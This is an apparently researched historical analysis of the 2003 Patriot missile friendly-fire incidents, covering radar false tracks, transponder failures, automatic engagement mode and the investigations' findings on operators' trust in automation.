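
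The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, described the same trade-off in general terms. Total losses are lowest somewhere between never firing, which prevents fratricide but leads to heavy losses from enemy attacks, and firing at everything, which kills many of a force's own people. The policy that minimizes fratricide is therefore usually not the one that saves the most lives. The board also thought that combining many sources of identification was becoming too much for people and that the military needed to automate more of it.

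However, its argument does not justify leaving any weapon permanently on one setting. The best balance depends on how many enemies and friends are in the sky, and the board said commanders must adjust their rules to the situation.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The 2003 war was very different from a saturation attack. A later Defense Science Board task force (2005) counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days. In the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights), or more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

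Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, and Iraq's air force did not fly. Philip Coyle, who had run the Pentagon's test office from 1994 to 2001, asked the Los Angeles Times why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all.

The rules for engaging an object depended on how the computers had classified it, so a friendly jet labeled a missile was subject to the rules for missiles. Limiting Patriot to missile defense therefore did not protect aircraft from the most important error, being misclassified as missiles.

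With so many flights, even a very rare error was also likely to happen eventually. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts only 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the whole war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. This means 18% of the engagements were wrong.

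Both figures are correct. The first measures a pilot's risk on a single flight, but a Patriot officer who has just been told that a missile is coming needs something closer to the second, which shows how often the batteries' engagements were mistakes.

The table applies the same error rate to an invented attack with 200 enemy missiles and 400 friendly sorties.

| | Iraq, 2003 | Invented mass attack |
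|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles engaged | 9 | 200 |
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 400 |
| Mistaken engagements per sortie | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Mistaken engagements expected | 2 (actual number) | 0.02 |
| Share of all engagements that are wrong | 18% | About 0.01% |

In the invented attack, the batteries would shoot at a friendly aircraft only about once in 50 such raids. The same computers with the same error rate would look almost perfect because the mix of objects in the sky, which statisticians call the base rate, has changed.

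These numbers are only illustrative. Many of the 41,000 sorties never passed near a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did was higher than one in 20,500. Others passed several batteries, and with about 60 deployed, the board thought Patriot radars might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two events are also too few to establish a reliable rate.

A real mass attack might well produce more errors per flight because of debris, jamming and the number of radars at work. But even if the rate were 100 times higher, the invented attack would produce only about two mistaken engagements, or 1% of the total. A commander facing 200 missiles might accept that, but two mistakes for nine missiles are much harder to justify.

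The board reached a similar conclusion without doing a calculation. It described Patriot's operation in 2003 as largely automatic, a design "needed for heavy missile attacks" but poorly suited to the war that took place. It recommended giving operators more control.

Automation still had some justification in 2003. Commanders feared chemical warheads, so they wanted to hit missiles high up and protect large areas. The Iraqi missiles also had short ranges, which left little time to engage them. The board thought these conditions made the engagements somewhat demanding, even though the missiles were fairly slow. A crew may therefore need a computer to prepare the shot even against a single missile. The risk of saturation does not strengthen this case when missiles arrive one or two at a time.

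Commanders also could not know in advance that Iraq would fire so few missiles, but they quickly learned that no Iraqi aircraft were flying and that many of their own aircraft were in the air.

### Warnings before the war

By 2003, the Army had had evidence of the danger for at least 12 years. The phantom missiles of 1991 showed that friendly equipment could make Patriot fire at nothing. Hawley also mentions several reports, which he calls anecdotal, of near-fratricides in that war attributed to wrong classifications in automatic mode. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in the 1991 war.

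Tests and exercises provided stronger evidence:

- **Early 1990s.** A Pentagon report of 1996, quoted in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, found "very high 'fratricide' levels" in Patriot tests from this period.
- **1997, 2000 and 2002.** The military confirmed to CBS News that Patriots with simulated missiles had friendly-fire problems in exercises in all three years. In one case, a battery with real missiles would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s.
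- **March 2000 and April 2002.** A spokesperson for Joint Forces Command told Boese that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in the first of these exercises and had made further "unintended engagements" in the second.

Earlier tests had also shown that electronic identification was weak, according to an Army briefing on lessons from 2003, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. Aircraft transponders had received so many queries that they jammed, and crews could still positively identify too small a share of aircraft.

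It is harder to establish how clearly these warnings reached the people who could act on them. Coyle told CBS News that the people running the program should have known about the misidentifications and that he believed they did. But *Patriot PAC-3 Missile System*, the public summary for 1998 from his own office, DOT&E, does not mention friendly aircraft. It covers interceptors, software schedules and damage to targets, and describes the program as progressing satisfactorily.

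Hawley found the same gap when he reviewed 20 years of the Army's human-factors work on Patriot. Operational tests had shown that the system misclassified tracks, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and training did not prepare operators for it. The Army assumed that crews would catch the errors, and nobody tested whether they could. Officials often dismissed human failures in tests as training problems to fix later, and mostly never fixed them. Hawley also found no mention of the Vincennes in the Patriot assessments, although specialists elsewhere had widely discussed it as a failure of people working with complex systems.

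His own warning dates from 1992, when he wrote a paper at Fort Bliss, the Army's center for air defense, on what automation research meant for air defense crews. He urged the developers of Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but by his account he "got nowhere". The paper stayed unpublished. After the 2003 shootdowns, he gave it to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and a technical specialist on the investigating team told him it had predicted everything that happened.

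That praise is difficult to check. The version that Hawley and two colleagues published in 2005 cites research from long after 1992 and refers to the war in Iraq, so it cannot show exactly what he had written before. A better test is Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, an Army research note based on work from 1992 and 1993. It warns that operators who mostly watch a computer may be slow to notice something abnormal and may have lost the skills they need to step in. It also says that badly designed automation often does the most damage at critical moments, when events are moving fast.

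The note therefore predicted the human side of the problem well, but its description of the danger does not mention the technical side, which was that friendly jets were mislabeled as missiles. Hawley thought engagements had become too fast for a return to manual control. He proposed studying "flexible automation", which would let operators hand tasks to the computer when they were busy and take them back later, as a driver does with cruise control. Such a system could have suited both a mass attack and a sky full of friendly aircraft.

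### How reliance on the mode grew

After 1991 the Army trained Patriot crews mainly to defend against ballistic missiles. According to the Army briefing, this focus lasted 12 years, and some of the skills officers needed to follow everything else in the air had "atrophied". Semi-automatic mode depended on those skills. A crew that rarely practices telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones will find it harder to manage without the computer's classification.

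The Army made this worse by cutting training for operators and crews and, according to Hawley, by assigning inexperienced soldiers to key posts at the batteries and at battalion headquarters. Supervising automatic mode well takes considerable expertise, because the operator has to understand when the computer is likely to be wrong. But the mode can appear to need less skill than manual control, since on most days the crew only have to watch, so it was easy to mistake automation for a substitute for experience.

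The Pentagon spent about $3 billion on improving Patriot between the two wars, much of it on hitting ballistic missiles. Coyle said that preventing friendly fire never received as much money or attention as hitting the target. One upgrade enabled the software to recognize and counter anti-radiation missiles. This helped batteries protect themselves, but it also meant the computers could mistake a friendly aircraft for yet another kind of missile.

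Hawley describes the change as gradual. Each upgrade left operators with a little less to do by hand, until their main job was supervision, while the Army kept training and testing them much as before. A requirement for "positive human control" did little to slow the shift to supervision. Nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and in Hawley's experience officials considered the requirement met as long as somebody was sitting at the console.

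## What happened in the three Patriot incidents of 2003?

Between 22 March and 2 April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, and an American pilot fired on another battery. In both shootdowns, a person's action led to the launch. The crew that hit the Tornado decided to fire. On 2 April, an officer meant only to ready launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired.

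### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 2348 Greenwich Mean Time on 22 March, which was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait, so both dates appear in later accounts. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet. He and his navigator died instantly.

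The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for identifying such a missile were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent. The RAF board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

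The crew queried the track's IFF and got no reply. This check was weaker than it seemed because the computer had already counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a missile. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, the battery was under "weapons tight" orders, which allowed it to engage only targets identified as hostile. Those orders did not protect the Tornado, because the computer had classified it as a missile and therefore as hostile.

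Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault, and there was evidence that the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for returning with a failed transponder, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the fault. Some press accounts claimed that the crew had failed to switch the transponder on. The board considered whether the navigator had turned it off, by accident or on purpose, and concluded that he had not.

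In a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, Patriot batteries "fired on" half of the friendly planes that strayed into their zones when jamming blocked radio and IFF, according to UPI (2003). With IFF restored, the figure fell to 6%.

The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made the accident more likely. That is true only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, and a power failure might have disabled both modes.

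The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery, which had proper voice and data links. The board believed that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Cove adds that the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF. A crew with the full picture might therefore have seen that the "missile" was flying with an identified British jet and following the published route into its base. The planners who wrote the return procedures might have chosen another route if they had taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

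The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove reports three minutes between the computer's classification and the destruction of the aircraft. Both figures can be correct if the three minutes include the crew's repeated IFF query and the interceptor's flight.

The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed. UPI describes a simulation in a 1995 paper that supports the general idea. Waiting 60 seconds after detection cut the likelihood of fratricide by 86% without letting any more hostile aircraft through. However, the simulation was about aircraft, and if a crew waits a minute before engaging a real anti-radiation missile, they may lose their radar and the people near it may die.

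The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile, and The Cove also describes them querying the track again and then firing a single missile at it. The computer mislabeled the track, but there is no evidence that it fired by itself. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, also found that the crew fired the missile, acting within the rules and in what they believed was self-defense.

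U.S. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The British list is more convincing, because a failed transponder should not be enough for a Patriot battery to classify an aircraft as a missile.

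Riggs (2004), in the Texas television report *Blue On Blue*, reports a different classification for the Tornado. His Army sources told him the battery's radar had shown it as an incoming cruise missile, and elsewhere he writes that both downed jets had appeared as ballistic missiles. The RAF board is the better source on this point because it had witness statements from both countries and worked alongside the American investigators.

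### The F-16

An American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf on 24 March after the battery's radar locked on the jet, according to a Central Command statement issued the next day and carried by Fox News. UPI dates the incident to 25 March, but it also dates the Tornado shootdown two days late.

Dewitte (2003), in *U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident*, identifies the jet as an F-16CJ on its way to a mission near Baghdad. The pilot fired a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, the class of weapon the other battery had thought it was facing two days earlier. The missile hit the Patriot's radar but injured nobody. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reported that the radar was destroyed, while Central Command said it was damaged.

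It is less clear what the pilot saw on his warning equipment. Central Command said only that the battery had locked on. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon test chief, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot probably knew a ground missile radar was tracking him but may not have known it was a Patriot. This was an informed guess made a few weeks after the event, but the Defense Science Board later supported it, writing that the attacker believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

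Many allied pilots considered the Patriot a greater threat than any surface-to-air missile Iraq had, according to Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*. This does not show that this pilot recognized the radar.

UPI cites a Washington Post report that the battery's crew had taken cover from incoming artillery and left the system in automatic mode. If so, the computer selected and tracked the F-16 with nobody at the console to question the choice or break the lock. This account rests on a single press report, which Central Command did not confirm.

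A lock-on also does not prove that the battery was about to fire, because the radar must track an object before a crew or computer can decide what to do about it. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a notice for a *60 Minutes* broadcast, says Patriots attacked friendly targets three of the 12 times they were used. That count seems to include the F-16, although the battery did not fire at it.

Central Command said it was investigating to find procedural changes that would protect both pilots and Patriot crews. The Defense Science Board heard from Army and Air Force investigators in October 2003, but its public summary covers this incident in one sentence and omits why the battery had locked on and what warning the pilot received.

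### Missiles that were not there

Robert Riggs spent the weeks before the invasion with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery. He saw two faults. Sometimes a friendly aircraft appeared on the screens as a ballistic missile. More often the screens showed a missile where there was nothing. The Army called these "spurious" tracks, and by his account there were hundreds of them during the war.

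Once, soldiers in the battalion's operations center were concentrating on an incoming missile symbol when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative, and one officer wrote daily reports on the problem for higher headquarters. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practice telling them from real ones.

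A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the invasion. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an information paper from September 2003, acknowledges that Patriot units in different parts of the theater did not share information about such anomalies.

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, proposed a mechanism. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. It sends a pulse, waits for it to return, multiplies the delay by the speed of light and halves the result, since the pulse has traveled out and back. Suppose a second, similar radar is tracking the same aircraft. The first radar may pick up an echo of the second one's pulse and time it as if it were its own. As Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, sets it out, the error depends on two quantities:

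apparent distance = true distance + (c × Δt + ΔR) / 2

Here c is the speed of light, Δt is how much later the second radar sent its pulse, and ΔR is how much farther the second radar is from the aircraft.

For example, an aircraft might be 40 kilometers from the first radar and 50 from the second, and the second radar might transmit 100 millionths of a second after the first. Light travels 30 kilometers in that time. Adding the 10-kilometer difference between the two distances and halving the total gives an error of 20 kilometers, so the first radar shows the real aircraft at 40 kilometers and a "ghost" at 60.

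The formula also implies that the ghost can move much faster than the aircraft. If the gap between the two radars' pulses shrinks by seven millionths of a second every second, the ghost approaches at an extra kilometer per second. That is about Mach 3, the top speed Riggs gives for Iraqi missiles.

These figures are invented to show the arithmetic, and the title of Postol's paper indicates that he was guessing. But his mechanism fits the conditions of 2003, when dozens of Patriot radars were working in the same region. It differs from the fault of 1991, when stray energy entered through the back of the radar. John Pike, a defense analyst whose organization found an internal Army briefing on the problem, told Riggs that the system was more like a haunted house than a machine with a single ghost. He doubted that there was only one cause.

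### The order to make launchers ready

After the Tornado shootdown, a British commander assured his crews that the Americans had revised Patriot's rules and that there was no more danger of an accidental engagement. According to Hawley, the American response included putting the launchers on standby, so the batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at each target before engaging it.

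Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala, as wingman to his squadron commander. In his last email home, he had written about avoiding the Patriot batteries. Official accounts date his death to 2 April, while Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003* gives 0045 local time on 3 April. Time zones probably explain the difference, as with the Tornado, because it was still 2 April in Greenwich.

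Central Command released a summary of its investigation in December 2004. Together with Hawley's account and Riggs's unnamed sources, it gives the following sequence:

1. A battery's computer reported an Iraqi ballistic missile, and the crew told the battalion's command center.
2. The command center also designated the track as a missile.
3. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile as well. Its screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself.
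4. The crews and the command center took each other's reports as confirmation.
5. The tactical director at the command center ordered launchers to ready.
6. The computer, still in automatic mode, launched two interceptors.
7. White radioed that he could see two missiles. Within about ten seconds they had destroyed his aircraft.

In automatic mode, the order in the fifth step amounted to an order to fire, because only the standby setting was preventing a launch. According to Hawley, the tactical director wanted to prepare for an engagement and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

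The standby rule was therefore seriously flawed because it relied on people to take a second look before readying the launchers. An officer who believes a missile is seconds away will naturally want the launchers ready while he checks. A switch that blocked the engagement would have let him do both. UPI lists such a switch among Patriot's override functions, an "engage hold" that stops automatic launches at a chosen target.

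A display page called "track amplification data" would have shown the crew whether the track was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. But Riggs reports that the interceptors had launched before anyone could look at the page.

The second battery's report also deserved less weight than it got. Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes operators who became "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting the same hostile missile. But both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so if interference between radars had created the track, a second Patriot might well have shown the same false missile.

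Patriot crews had difficulty confirming tracks with other systems. The U.S. Army paper lists a failure to receive early warning of ballistic missiles over two communications networks, and notes that Patriot was probably the only system that could detect the short-range ones. Crews therefore could not assume a track was false just because other sensors had not reported it.

### How an interceptor found a real aircraft

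Hawley thinks there was no missile, only a false track caused by electromagnetic interference between radars or other equipment. An interceptor fired at a false track should normally hit nothing, but he says the interceptors that night were PAC-3s, the newest type, which carry their own seeker and destroy a target by flying into it.

The battery guides a PAC-3 toward the position its computer predicts for the target. Near that point, the missile's seeker turns on and steers it toward whatever it detects. The supposed ballistic missile did not exist, but White's jet was close enough for the seeker to pick up. A seeker detects echoes and cannot query a transponder, so even a working IFF could not have diverted the missile. White's father told UPI that the missile appeared to have hit the cockpit directly, which is consistent with this kind of weapon.

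### Where the accounts of the F/A-18 conflict

| | Central Command's summary | Hawley | Riggs's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the screens showed | The F/A-18, mistaken for a missile | A false track with no missile behind it | The F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, plus a second, unknown target |
| Cause of the error | Not explained | Electromagnetic interference | A known problem with false tracks |
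| The order | Bring the battery to launch status | Bring launchers to ready, intended as preparation | Bring launchers up, which started an automated launch |
| Discipline | None warranted, according to a spokeswoman | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director | Not reported |

The three accounts agree that an order about the launchers' status led to the launch. The Washington Post wrote that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, but this seems to be a loose paraphrase of the summary. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying that the center ordered the battery "to launch status" and that two interceptors were launched. The summary adds that the soldiers had violated procedures for obtaining that status, without saying which ones. The entries on discipline are also compatible, since a board can recommend a reprimand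 that commanders never issue.

The accounts disagree mainly about what the computers were tracking. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported that Central Command said in April 2003 that a Patriot battery had locked on to the Hornet. Central Command's later summary still says the plane was misidentified. In Hawley's version, the computers were tracking something that did not exist, and the interceptors came across the plane by accident.

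A Pentagon official told UPI that a ballistic warhead looks entirely different from a fighter jet. Interference is therefore a more plausible source of the ballistic track than a simple misidentification. The Tornado's case was easier to explain, because an anti-radiation missile and a descending jet can fly in similar ways.

Postol's mechanism could reconcile the two versions. A ghost created by an echo from White's jet would appear in the jet's true direction but at the wrong distance and speed. The operators would in a sense have been detecting his aircraft, as Central Command says, while following a false track, as Hawley says. Interceptors sent toward the ghost would also have flown in roughly the right direction to meet the jet. Nobody has published data that would confirm this.

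Such data may not exist. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, and soldiers had often complained about breakdowns and a shortage of spare parts. The Defense Science Board says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents. The investigators of this shootdown seem to have had much less recorded data than those of the Vincennes, who could check the crew's memories against computer tapes.

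### Crews who held their fire

White's squadron commander was nearly shot down too. According to Riggs, the commander's F/A-18 changed from an unknown track to a ballistic missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. They had more time than Echo Battery, the unit that hit White, because they were farther from the supposed missile and it was not about to land on them.

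The next day Echo Battery's radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command center and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. The sources thought the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft. These accounts come from unnamed soldiers, but they suggest that crews could reject a false label when they had time to check it or a strong reason to doubt it.

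After the launch at White, an operator could in principle still have saved him, since Patriot's "hold fire" command destroys missiles in flight. According to Hawley, the Army's board thought there was enough evidence at the time to do this, but he considers that hindsight. White's aircraft was hit less than ten seconds after he saw the launch, so someone would have had to read the speed, realize the mistake and give the command almost at once.

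| | Tornado, 22 March | F-16, 24 March | F/A-18C, 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| False input | The computer labeled a descending jet an anti-radiation missile | The pilot took a Patriot radar for an enemy one | The computers reported a ballistic missile that did not exist |
| Missing information | An IFF reply, Mode 1 codes and the wider air picture | Whose radar had locked on | The track's speed, independent confirmation, and awareness that the batteries were in automatic mode |
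| Time available | About one minute to decide | Not made public | Seconds before the predicted impact; less than ten more after White saw the launch |
| Human step before the shot | The Patriot crew chose to launch | The pilot chose to fire | The tactical director ordered launchers to ready |
| Last point at which someone could have stopped it | The crew could have waited for the label to change or, in principle, aborted the missile in flight | The pilot could have held fire; an operator could have broken the lock if anyone was at the console | The director could have kept the launchers on standby; after that, only destroying the interceptors in flight would have worked |

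## What did the inquiries say about the Patriot crews' trust in automation?

In both Patriot shootdowns, soldiers accepted a false label from a computer. The British, Army and civilian investigators who examined why largely agreed that the Army had taught its crews to trust the software. In its public findings on the Tornado, US Central Command attributed the error to the jet's transponder and did not mention training. The inquiries also disagreed about whether anyone deserved punishment.

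### The investigations and their evidence

| Body | Question it addressed | Evidence | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF board of inquiry | What caused the loss of the Tornado | Wreckage, the jet's data recorder, witness statements from both countries | A six-page Ministry of Defence summary |
| US Army boards | What went wrong in the fratricides | Not public | The reports are classified, but Hawley quotes phrases from them |
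| US Central Command | What happened, and whether anyone was at fault | Not public | A press release on the Tornado and a summary on the F/A-18 |
| Defense Science Board | What lessons Patriot and its planned successor should take from the war | About 40 briefings | A short summary; the full report is classified |
| Patriot Vigilance project, Army Research Laboratory | How the Army had reached a point where such incidents could happen | Army board documents, interviews around Fort Bliss, observation of training | Technical reports and articles |

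These bodies drew on overlapping evidence. The British board and the Army's investigators exchanged information openly. Army, Air Force and Central Command officers briefed the Defense Science Board, and the Vigilance team read the Army boards' documents.

The British board found that Patriot crews learn "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Hawley, apparently quoting an Army board, describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The wording is so similar that both phrases probably come from the same witnesses or training material, which makes them weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Before psychologists criticized the training, a U.S. Army information paper of September 2003 had said that training problems might have contributed to the friendly fire.

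The Defense Science Board was not fully independent. Its government adviser, Michael Eison, came from the Army office that managed Patriot, and he gave five of the seven opening briefings. Raytheon, which makes the system, gave another. The published list of briefings names officers, officials, engineers and contractors, but no members of a Patriot crew. The board still criticized how the Army ran the system.

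### The Tornado's transponder and the battery's training

Central Command announced its findings on the Tornado on 14 May 2004. As DVIDS reported, the investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined. The Ministry of Defence published its summary the same month. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown and that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

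But the board also faulted the rules, which it thought were not robust enough to protect a misidentified friendly aircraft. It described the crew as fully trained but criticized their training, in which they had practiced against generic threats and had not concentrated on the weapons Iraq owned or on recognizing false alarms.

These findings are compatible with Central Command's, because a crew can follow bad rules without being negligent. But better transponders for the Air Force and its allies would have been enough only if the transponder was the whole problem. If the British board was right, the Army also had to change Patriot and its training. The board had no authority over the Army, so it could only recommend that the American boards receive its full report and that British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

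The board also criticized its own side. It faulted the planning of the return route and thought the instructions for flying without a working transponder were misleading.

Central Command took much longer to report on the F/A-18, releasing its summary more than 20 months after Lieutenant White's death because its commander, General John Abizaid, had asked for a review of the findings. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that she did not know what the review had concluded. A broken transponder could not explain this shootdown, and Central Command published no explanation of the computers' error.

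### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004. It judged Patriot's defense against ballistic missiles a substantial success, counting eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It also named three shortfalls that it believed contributed to the fratricides. The task force had too little data to establish exact causes, so the shortfalls are best read as weaknesses that made such incidents more likely.

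The board first addressed identification friend or foe (IFF). Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Philip Coyle, the former test chief, told Government Executive that identification had clearly not been a priority in developing the equipment. This shortfall matters a great deal for the Tornado but much less for the F/A-18, because if the computers were tracking a missile that did not exist, there was no transponder there to answer a query.

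The board's next concern was shared situational awareness. It found that the communication links between Patriot, Aegis ships and AWACS radar planes, the ability to match tracks and the overall design for sharing information were all inadequate, although people tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged and matched tracks. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", as the one that shot down the Tornado was.

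Better links would not necessarily have saved White, however, because the units involved that night did share their reports, which only reinforced the same mistake.

The remaining shortfall was Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. The board found the largely automatic system a poor match for the war and noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley quotes an unclassified extract from the board's full report that recommends training operators on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

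Only this one of the three shortfalls clearly applies to both shootdowns. It is also the broadest, since it covers both the machine and the training. The public summary does not explain which part did the most harm.

### How the Vigilance project explained the trust

The Vigilance project began when Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked in an email how to make Patriot operators vigilant at the right time. He described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted an explanation of how air defense had reached a point where the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, not another reconstruction of them.

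Hawley's team spent most of the summer and fall of 2004 on the question and briefed Vane that October. Their model runs as follows:

1. **Leftover jobs.** Designers automated functions and expected operators to take care of whatever the computers could not handle. They paid little attention to what those remaining jobs were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how reliable the crew and computer would be together. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation".
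2. **Known errors.** The software kept misclassifying tracks even after operational tests had exposed the problem.
3. **Lost warnings.** Information about these errors did not reach operator training, tactics or unit procedures.
4. **Misplaced confidence.** After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, its users went on believing that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles.
5. **Rote drills.** Crews practiced fixed routines, and evaluators tested them on those routines. Crews who did well believed they were ready for combat, although they had little practice in working out an unfamiliar situation.
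6. **Inexperienced crews.** Inexperienced soldiers often held key posts.
7. **Automation bias.** Operators with this preparation monitored the system poorly and did what it recommended.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that the system's errors were already known, because test reports recorded the misclassifications and public accounts of exercises before the war agree with them. The claim that the designers did not consider the work left to the operator also rests on documents, but partly on what they omit. An assessment could leave out this work even if the designers had considered it. However, Hawley also had firsthand knowledge from taking part in the early studies of the system.

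He is less definite about what happened to the warnings, writing that users either did not hear about the problems or heard and took little effective action. The British finding about false alarms supports the idea that training neglected the problem. But the soldiers whom the reporter Robert Riggs met in Kuwait knew about the false tracks, so confidence in the software was not universal, even if it was the official attitude.

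Soldiers who deferred to the computer were acting roughly in line with official Army guidance. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement Patriot's default and warned that crews would have very little time to decide once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile.

An Army board criticized the training for "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment" and thought Patriot was too lethal a weapon for crews with such limited training. The Vigilance team observed training directly, but only after the war. The British board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. This is consistent with the Army board's criticism, because a crew can meet a standard that is too low.

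The claim about inexperience is the weakest. None of the public findings states how long the soldiers in either shootdown had held their posts. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley describes heavy turnover in Patriot units and attributes some of it to the demands of two ongoing wars. The war in Iraq was only days old when the Tornado was shot down, so that part of the turnover cannot explain any inexperience among the 2003 crews. The Cove nevertheless lists turnover among the causes of the Tornado's loss, citing the Army's research.

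How the project began is also a problem, because Vane's request already mentioned a "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation", which was very close to what the team concluded. Hawley had been warning about automatic mode since 1992 and told his director that the shootdowns had not surprised him. Neither fact makes the model wrong, but the project did not set out to test trust against other explanations, such as radar interference or a lack of time.

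### Did the crews show automation bias?

Experiments have found automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. The difference between the two groups shows how much error the automation added. No such comparison exists for the Patriot crews, so nobody can calculate how many of them would have made the same mistake without the computer's label.

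Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, a person follows the computer without looking at contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, the person sees the contrary evidence and follows the computer anyway. Both forms require such evidence to exist, and a mistake caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as either.

By this test, the case against the crew that shot down the Tornado is weak. They checked the label by querying the aircraft's IFF, and after that the main evidence they had left was the track's flight path. The British board thought the label would probably have changed, which suggests that good contrary evidence was about to appear but not that it was already on the screen.

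Hawley says the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide, while the British board, which had witness statements, says they had about a minute. The British figure is better supported. Hawley's figure would weaken his own diagnosis, because a crew with 10 seconds can check very little.

Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. This fits the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew chose to fire. It also shows that requiring human approval achieves little when the person has almost nothing to go on except the computer's answer.

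The F/A-18 is a better candidate for the weak form, because nobody checked the display page with the track's speed before the launch, and the speed was evidence against a missile. The soldiers had only seconds, though. Trust helps explain why the command center believed the track was a missile, but the launch followed from a different mistake, the tactical director's order to ready the launchers.

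Jovchevski and colleagues go further, writing that investigations found operators obeyed the system even though they had noticed it was unreliable. They cite a 2004 paper by Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automation. A journal article, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, similarly describes Patriot's displays as confusing and often incorrect, though it misdates the war to 2004. The public findings of the British board and the Defense Science Board do not report that either crew saw such errors and fired anyway.

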